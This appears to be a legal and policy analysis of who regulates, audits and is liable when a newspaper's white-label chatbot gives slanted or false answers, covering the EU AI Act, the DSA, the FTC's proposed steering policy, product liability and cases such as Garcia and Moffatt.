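Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on the provider's intended purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a system whose purpose doesn't match a listed use can't be high-risk, and that the provider has to decide whether it matches before the product goes on sale. The Act determines that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

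A chatbot like Dean.Bot, built to win votes for a candidate, would easily qualify, but the newspaper's chatbot wouldn't as long as its documents describe a tool for finding local news. A company that wanted to influence the ballot covertly would leave that aim out of the manual. If a regulator obtained a prompt telling the chatbot to turn readers against the cap, it could treat the prompt as better evidence of purpose than the brochure, but it would first need a reason to ask for the prompt. EPD had already judged that the Act didn't seem to offer enough protection.

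If the newspaper wrote that instruction, it would change the chatbot's purpose and take on the duties of a high-risk provider. The vendor would then have to give the newspaper information and technical help. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, this obligation does not apply if the original provider expressly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can therefore avoid the obligation by adding a one-sentence exclusion to its terms.

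Classifying a chatbot as high-risk would create many of the records an auditor wants. The provider must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging, and the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months. But for systems that influence votes, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval. These rules don't apply until December 2027, and products already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

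### Large platforms and paid political messages

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year once the Commission has designated them. They must also assess each year how their services might harm elections and civic debate, and reduce those risks. Approved researchers can demand data from them to study the same risks.

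A regional newspaper is far too small for these duties, and publishing articles and offering a chatbot probably don't make it a platform. The DSA matters more for chatbots that are part of a larger service. Grok posts its replies on X, a designated platform, so X has to consider Grok's effects on elections. A general-purpose chatbot that searches the web for tens of millions of Europeans could count as a search engine. A white-label chatbot on hundreds of small news sites could reach as many people, but the DSA's size thresholds apply to each service separately, so the law might never cover it.

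The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, covers local referendums and has no minimum audience. It could apply alongside the AI Act, since Recital 62 of that Act leaves the advertising rules intact. If a landlords' association paid for the newspaper's chatbot to suggest the question "How many builders would the rent cap put out of work?", the newspaper would have to label the suggestion as a political advertisement, name the sponsor and link to details such as the amount paid. The association couldn't use data about readers' political opinions to target the question.

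The regulation exempts opinions that media express under their own editorial responsibility, unless somebody pays for them. The eleven editorials are clearly exempt. An answer that software assembles from them is probably exempt too, although no editor approved its wording. The regulation therefore applies to a landlord who pays to influence the chatbot, but not to an opinion editor who influences it without payment.

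### The FTC's theory of undisclosed steering

If the newspaper is American, it is subject to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC, the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces this ban. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and to affect the consumer's decisions about the product. Earlier AI cases mostly concerned advertising, such as the company DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

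On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed applying the same test to the aims built into a model. It warned that a company may be breaking the law if it skews its system's answers for ideological reasons that it hasn't disclosed (FTC, 2026). The FTC reasons that someone who asks a factual question usually wants a true answer, even if they don't say so, and has no reason to suspect that the company has given the system another goal. If the company has done so without disclosing it, it misleads the user, whatever its motive.

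Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that the theory covers companies that train or *configure* a model. A system prompt or a source filter is configuration, so the theory can apply to the newspaper. False statements that a model produces by accident, known as hallucinations, don't count as deception by themselves. IAPP's *A View from DC* points out that users can also ask for something other than accuracy, such as entertainment. A reader who requests a one-sided letter against the rent cap isn't deceived when the chatbot writes one.

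A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its system is for. The draft, reprinted in part in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), requires the company to make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those users requested or would expect. The notice can't be in the fine print, and it must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from users' expectations.

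A notice like that could do some good in a chatbot, judging by the warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested. But a newspaper that added one to a letter-writing tool couldn't assume it would protect readers, because warnings didn't help people who wrote with a biased assistant.

The FTC accepted comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date, and there has been no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would not directly bind anyone. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* says policy statements are normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to sue a company and persuade a court that its interpretation of Section 5 is correct.

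### Whose promise the reader relies on

Deception requires somebody to mislead the consumer, but the company in the chain that added the slant may never have communicated with the reader. The reader sees the newspaper's name, its description of the chatbot and perhaps a promise to give both sides of every ballot measure, so for most purposes the newspaper makes the representation. The developer's statements about accuracy appear on its own website and in documents for business customers, which readers of a local paper seldom see.

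The case is simple if the newspaper wrote the hidden instruction, because the same company made the promise and broke it. If the vendor secretly trained the model to argue against rent caps, the newspaper's promise is still false. Section 5 of the FTC Act generally doesn't require intent, so the FTC could act against the newspaper even though the vendor had deceived it. The vendor has also misled the newspaper, and the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers when a supplier deceives them.

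The FTC can sometimes also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive the public. It used this theory against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews, but set the order aside in December 2025. It is therefore uncertain how far up the supply chain the current Commission would pursue companies, and its draft doesn't settle who is responsible for a slant that one company creates and another presents to the public. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* advises both developers and deployers to check that their public claims match what the model was designed to do. It also advises them to document decisions about steering the model, and these documents would be very useful to an auditor.

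ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, doubts that the big developers have made any promise specific enough to be false. OpenAI warns in its terms that answers "may not always be accurate", and Gab uses the same words in the terms for its AI service. This warning is a good defence against a complaint about mistakes but a weaker one against a complaint about hidden aims, because it doesn't tell users that the operator has instructed the chatbot to take a side.

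Section 5 mostly doesn't apply to genuine nonprofits, so some deployers are outside the FTC's jurisdiction. These might include a charity that runs a local news site or a political group that pays for a bot like Dean.Bot.

### The free-speech objections

Groups that disagree about most technology policy have united against the FTC's proposal. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws but objects to "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government (*R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, 2026). Free Press, a media-reform group, wants AI companies to correct racial bias. In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) argue that the FTC would label disfavoured views as distortions, and that its key terms are too vague for companies to know what is forbidden. They see transparency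 and auditing as better answers.

The proposal has some support. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a Washington think tank concerned with national security, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer-protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical questions. Critics of the proposal object to the government deciding which answers have integrity, though few would dispute that integrity is a consumer-protection issue.

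*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the EFF* (2026) contains the fullest statement of the constitutional case. According to the comments, a model has no unaltered, neutral version for a company to depart from, because developers choose the training text and the answers that human raters should prefer, much as an editor makes choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Court also said that correcting the balance of private speech is not the government's job.

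The three groups ask the FTC to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its practices or carry a permanent disclaimer. American courts would almost certainly strike that down. The comparison makes the policy especially hard to defend for a chatbot that a newspaper bases on its own editorials.

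They don't think disclosure solves the problem. Under the 1985 case *Zauderer*, the government can make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and requiring it would force the company to condemn itself. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, another group that favours light regulation, also calls such a requirement compelled speech.

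The three groups also criticize the FTC's evidence. The Commission cites no survey or complaints to show what consumers expect, and its footnotes show companies advertising different things. xAI sells Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic stresses that it trains Claude to be safe and accurate. Users who choose between such products may well know that the makers have different priorities. The criticism is fair but applies less to white-label chatbots, whose users often don't know which model they are using or that anyone has altered it.

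The extent of First Amendment protection for a chatbot's answers is less settled than these comments suggest. ICLE quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where she wrote that a function has protection only if it is "inherently expressive". She also questioned whether choices a company leaves to an AI tool still express a person's judgment. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

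If courts follow Barrett's reasoning, a deliberate slant would have the strongest claim to protection. The opinion editor who adds a sentence about builders is making an editorial choice, whereas nobody is expressing a view when fine-tuning on finance questions happens to move the chatbot to the right. Yet the FTC's theory covers only deliberate slants.

A narrower case would avoid most of these objections. If the newspaper advertises that its chatbot never takes sides on ballot measures, but instructs it in its prompt to argue against the cap, the advertisement is false. The FTC could prove this by comparing the advertisement with the prompt, without deciding whether rent caps work. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, EFF and ICLE all accept that the FTC can police false claims about products. A newspaper that makes no such promise, or openly calls its chatbot conservative, would face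 little risk of such a case.

The three groups would also consider a law requiring companies to disclose their system prompts. They think it might survive a constitutional challenge because the text already exists, so a company wouldn't have to describe its own beliefs. Such a law would reveal the sentence about builders, but not a slant from the training examples or the archive.

### What the FTC says about state law

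The proposal exists largely because of a dispute between the federal government and the states. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, President Trump ordered the FTC in December 2025 to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC answered that the ban overrides a state law where that law would make a company deceive consumers. Its main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it says pressures companies to alter answers to avoid discriminatory results.

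Colorado had already repealed and replaced the original act. Even the original didn't expressly require companies to build in any ideology, only to guard against algorithmic discrimination. ICLE knows of no state AI law that would make it impossible to obey both the state and the FTC Act, which is the usual test for a direct conflict. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that an agency can't displace state law through a statement that lacks the force of law. The FTC has a stronger case for its much narrower claim that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception.

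The argument has little bearing on the newspaper. Colorado's original law covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, not how chatbots discuss ballot measures. California has a more relevant law, which bans using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people into thinking it is human. A chatbot labeled "AI assistant" therefore complies, however slanted its answers are.

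The newer state laws on frontier models, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to the largest developers and concern catastrophic risks such as mass casualties. Any outside audit they require covers those risks. A vendor that retrains a small open-weight model for newspapers has no duties under these laws.

### Whether anyone has to run an audit

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law requires anyone to measure how a white-label chatbot such as the newspaper's affects its users' opinions. The DSA's audits come closest to a general requirement, but they apply to very large services and examine how each company manages its risks, so an auditor could approve a platform's procedures without running any experiments on its users.

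The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, and the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 includes harmful manipulation among those risks. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has to consider whether its model could distort the beliefs of large numbers of people through persuasion or deception. This assessment could produce good evidence of how persuasive a base model is. It wouldn't cover the newspaper's prompt or archive, and the newspaper's open-weight model may well be too small for the duty to apply.

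To check in a voluntary audit whether the chatbot answers left-wing and right-wing subscribers differently, the newspaper would need data about their political opinions, which European privacy law protects especially strictly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. It isn't certain that political slant is one of them, so the newspaper would be wise to ask subscribers for consent.

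The tenants' group can send its test results to a national regulator in the EU or to the FTC in the United States. Either could demand the prompt, the training examples and the logs if it opened an investigation. Neither has to investigate, and these laws don't give the group a right to see the records itself.

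## Who is liable for harm from an altered chatbot

The tenants' group could also go to court, where a judge can order a company to hand over its records. But a lawsuit requires an injury that the law recognises, and a changed opinion rarely counts as one. If a reader asks the newspaper's chatbot about the rent cap, finds its arguments convincing and votes no, the reader has lost no money and suffered no physical harm. Leaflets and editorials change people's minds too, and voters can't normally sue over that.

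A tenant whose rent rises after the cap fails has a loss, but would have to prove that the cap would have passed without the chatbot. Suppose 3,000 voters asked the chatbot about the cap and it moved one in a hundred of them from yes to no. Velez and colleagues measured a change of about that size after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, though it could have been chance. Those 30 switched votes would widen the margin by 60, so the chatbot may have decided the result if the cap lost by 40 votes, but not if it lost by 400. Even if the cap lost by 40, a court would probably treat the voters' decision as the legal cause of the higher rent.

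An altered chatbot can also cause injuries that courts do recognise. If it falsely tells readers that a local builder was convicted of fraud, the builder can sue for defamation. The builder would have to show that the statement was false and damaged their reputation, but not that anyone changed their mind about rent control.

Readers who paid for a subscription because the newspaper promised a neutral chatbot might have a claim for consumer deception. Each reader's claim would be worth at most what they paid, so suing makes sense only if many readers do it together. A reader who became ill partly because of a slanted answer about vaccines might have a personal injury claim. If the vendor broke a promise to disclose its fine-tuning, the newspaper could sue it for breach of contract. Each of these claims depends on a false statement, a broken promise or physical harm, so a slant score alone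 wouldn't be enough.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay, even if they weren't careless, for harm caused by defective products. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, the same date by which member states must put it into national law. Not all of them will be ready, as *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill. Until Austria passes one, an injured person there generally can't use the directive against a private company.

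Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but information doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice had already excluded information in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

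It is unclear whether the same reasoning protects a newspaper's chatbot. The newspaper would argue that an answer is information, like a printed column. An injured reader would argue that no journalist wrote the answer and that malfunctioning software caused the harm. The reader's argument is reasonable because the directive's exclusion refers to the content of files such as e-books, and a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until the software generates it.

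If the chatbot is a product, the newspaper is probably one of its manufacturers. Its argument that it merely uses someone else's system is much weaker here than under the AI Act. A company that puts its name on a product presents itself as the manufacturer and is liable as one, because the name suggests that it took part in production or accepts responsibility. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They are liable for harm to people even if they were not at fault, but not for customers' financial losses.

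The vendor is a manufacturer because it made the chatbot. The base model is a component, so its developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the vendor's instructions to the developer. A developer that published the weights for free may not be liable, because the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If this exemption applies, the vendor is liable for the model's defects. A developer that publishes weights to attract paying customers might still be acting commercially.

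Someone who *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee
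- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk

The rule adds little for the newspaper and the vendor, which are already manufacturers. It matters more for a specialist firm that retrains the model and passes the weights to the vendor. The firm could argue that developers who publish weights expect people to fine-tune them. It could also try to prove that the harm came from a part of the product it hadn't changed. That is much harder to prove for a language model than for a car with new brakes, because training a model on one subject can change its answers on others.

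### What an injured person can demand

The directive gives claimants access to evidence that the tenants' group would want. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to explain technical material clearly or compile a new document. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

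The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut the presumption, most obviously with logs showing which prompt and model produced the answer.

However, these powers exist only for claims about a closed list of harms:

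- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, apart from the product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally

Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy, discrimination and damage to reputation don't by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive. The builder would therefore have to rely on national defamation law for damage to its reputation. The tenants' group can't use the directive to get the prompt either, because a slanted answer about rent caps causes none of the harms the directive covers.

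The European Commission had proposed another law in September 2022 that might have helped the builder. It would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused damage and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October. The proposal dealt with proof and left the definition of damage mostly to national law, so it probably would not have made a changed opinion count as damage.

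Some members of the European Parliament want to revive plans for AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets duties that regulators enforce, and doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei discuss this gap, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

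### The supplier in *Garcia*

American courts have begun to decide how far up a chatbot's supply chain a plaintiff can sue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models.

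Google asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court refused. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in building it into the product and that integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google, and that Google had supplied intellectual property and computing services without which the app couldn't have existed. The court also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted, because Google's employees had studied the dangers of such models.

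The decision came before any trial, when a court has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Google denied them, and a spokesperson told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The settlement covered Google and the founders as well as Character.AI (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), so the component theory never went to trial.

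The developer of the newspaper's base model is in a weaker position than Google because the newspaper's vendor uses the developer's actual weights. The court said that using technology similar to what Google had made public wouldn't make Google a component supplier. But the developer is in a stronger position than Google in that it took no part in building the chatbot and doesn't know it exists, so a claimant would probably have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it.

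*Garcia* is less helpful to someone complaining about political slant. The court treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" within it. An argument against a rent cap is an idea, so a claimant might do better by attacking a design choice, such as an interface that presents a paid message as a neutral answer.

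### Vendors and false statements

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company in the middle of the chain. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, got none of them, and alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that its customers were the employers, not Workday itself. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the traditional job of screening applicants. The judge contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that only applies criteria the employer has set.

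The ruling interprets employment discrimination laws that expressly cover agents, so it doesn't apply directly to political answers, but the contrast with the spreadsheet is still useful. A vendor whose software only follows the newspaper's prompt resembles the maker of a spreadsheet, while one that fine-tunes the model and ranks the sources helps decide what readers see.

The activist Robby Starbuck has sued two developers over false statements. He sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled in August without a ruling on whether Meta was liable, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

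In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over answers that falsely linked him to sexual assault and white nationalism. Some came from Gemma, an open-weight model that Google offers to developers. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had used developer tools to provoke the false answers and hadn't identified anyone who was misled by them. That defence would be much weaker if a newspaper's chatbot ran on Gemma and made the same statements, because thousands of readers might see them under the name of an organisation they trust for facts.

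Defamation claims against AI companies can also fail for ordinary legal reasons. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A builder who isn't a public figure would usually have less to prove.

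Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, may offer chatbot companies little protection. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. This makes sense because a chatbot writes its own sentences. A chatbot that quoted a reader's comment word for word would be a harder case.

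### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025 to create national product liability rules for AI. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill would treat deployers like developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

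In other cases the bill generally directs claims to the developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* notes that a deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general would have four years to sue.

The bill defines harm unusually broadly, including reputational injury and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It comes closer than any other law in this section to recognising political manipulation as an injury. A secret campaign to deceive voters might qualify, but a one-sentence instruction to the chatbot to consider local builders surely wouldn't.

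The division between developer and deployer fits white-label chatbots poorly. PolicyRisk describes a limit on strict liability when a deployer has made a major *unauthorised* change. But the newspaper's vendor invites the newspaper to write the system prompt, so if the newspaper writes a slanted one, it can say that it used the product as its maker intended. The bill would work better here if liability depended on who made the harmful change, whether or not anyone had authorised it.

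The AI LEAD Act was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and PolicyRisk showed no votes on it in August. Newer proposals are narrower or less advanced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

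### Five ways to divide liability

Many people's first instinct is to make each company pay for harm from the layer it controls. Raman and colleagues argue similarly, in their work on fairness, that a company's responsibilities should match its actual influence over a model's outputs. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the economic reason in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. By that standard, the newspaper should be liable for harm caused by a sentence in its prompt, because it can delete the sentence in a minute and the developer can't.

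Under this rule, the claimant must prove which layer caused the answer before anyone has to pay. An outsider seldom has the access needed to do that, and when layers overlap, even an insider may be unable to divide the blame. The builder could therefore prove that the chatbot made a false statement and still lose against all three companies. Liability by layer is fair to the companies but nearly useless to an outsider unless the companies have to disclose their records or carry the burden of proof.

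Holding the deployer liable first avoids that problem. In 2020 the European Parliament backed a proposal by Axel Voss, a German member, to make the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. It compared an operator's control over the risk to a car owner's, and noted that the operator is often the first company the injured person can identify. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

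Under this rule, the builder would sue the newspaper, and the newspaper would try to recover the money from the vendor or developer. The newspaper is better placed than the builder to trace the cause because it knows its own prompt and can demand records under its contract. But it may be the poorest of the three companies, and it could end up paying for a fault in weights it has never seen. A newspaper therefore has good reason to insist on access to logs before it signs the contract.

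Both the AI LEAD Act and the EU directive treat a company that substantially modifies a product much like the original developer. The modifier knows what it changed, and the developer may never hear of it. A court can also compare the model before and after the change, which makes its task easier. But the word "substantially" leaves a gap, because a vendor, a reseller and a newspaper might each make a change too small to qualify, even if the three changes together produce the harmful answer.

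In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine whether governments should directly regulate companies that modify other developers' AI models. They recognise that fine-tuning can increase risks, which may undermine rules that apply only to the original developer. But these companies are numerous and varied, and regulating them directly could be hard to enforce and costly for small firms. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules that make upstream developers reduce the risks of later modification, while governments watch for signs that they need to regulate downstream companies. For comparison, they look at generic drugs, modified aircraft and chemicals.

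Their priorities make sense for severe dangers such as cyberattacks, which a developer can partly prevent by limiting what customers can do with a model. They make less sense for political slant. A developer can't practically stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model to oppose rent caps, and most people wouldn't want developers to decide which opinions customers may express. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung also consider clarifying how existing liability law applies to downstream developers, which seems more useful in the newspaper's case.

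Joint liability lets the injured person collect the whole loss from any liable company, and leaves the companies to divide it afterwards. The EU directive adopts this rule to protect injured people. The rule largely removes the need to prove which layer was responsible, though the claimant must still show that each company is liable. The usual objection is that a rich company with a small share of the fault can end up paying the whole loss, and many American states have limited joint liability for this reason. Developers might also refuse to supply small vendors or stop publishing weights.

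Others would offer companies legal protection in return for openness. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary certification of developers by private bodies that the government oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified information about their models.

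Granting companies immunity in exchange for audits could produce evidence before anyone gets hurt. But certifying a base model wouldn't reveal what the vendor or the newspaper later added to it, and the builder could lose the right to sue the only company able to pay damages. Immunity should at least be limited to the layers that the auditor examined. The EU's Product Liability Directive creates a similar incentive to produce evidence without granting immunity, because courts presume that a product is defective if the company withholds evidence.

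### Sharing a loss of $100,000

Suppose the builder loses contracts worth $100,000 because of the false statement about fraud, and a court finds all three companies at fault. The developer gets 20% of the blame for releasing a model that tends to mix up people who share a name. The vendor gets 50% for training the model to sound certain, and the newspaper gets 30% for ignoring the builder's first complaint. The vendor then goes bankrupt and can't pay anything.

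Under *several liability*, each company pays only its own share. The builder gets $20,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the newspaper, and loses the other $50,000. Under joint liability the builder can collect the full amount. If the two solvent companies split the missing share in proportion to their fault, they pay:

developer = $100,000 × 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = $40,000

newspaper = $100,000 × 30 ÷ (20 + 30) = $60,000

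Some legal systems split the missing share differently. If the builder collects the full damages from the newspaper, which can recover only the developer's original 20%, the newspaper bears $80,000.

| | Vendor can pay | Several liability, vendor bankrupt | Joint liability, missing share split | Joint liability, newspaper bears missing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
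| Vendor | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Newspaper | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Builder receives | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The percentages look more exact than they are. If a second expert blamed the vendor for 40% and the newspaper for 40%, the builder would get $60,000 instead of $50,000 under several liability, so a technical dispute about layers would change the compensation. Under joint liability the builder would still get $100,000, and only the division between the companies would change, to about $33,000 for the developer and $67,000 for the newspaper.

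Companies often try to agree in advance on who will pay through an *indemnity clause*, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. If the vendor had promised to cover claims about the chatbot and could still pay, it would also bear the newspaper's $30,000. Developers' API terms often do the reverse, requiring customers to cover claims that arise from the customers' own products. The protection that big developers advertise mostly concerns copyright.

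Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a company owes the injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves, and a small software maker can have its customer waive the right to recover money from it. The newspaper should check for that waiver, since its vendor may well be small enough to ask for one. It could also require the vendor to carry insurance, because a bankrupt vendor's indemnity is worth very little. If the indemnity covers only faults in the vendor's own work, the newspaper will need the vendor's version history to prove that such a fault caused the harmful answer.
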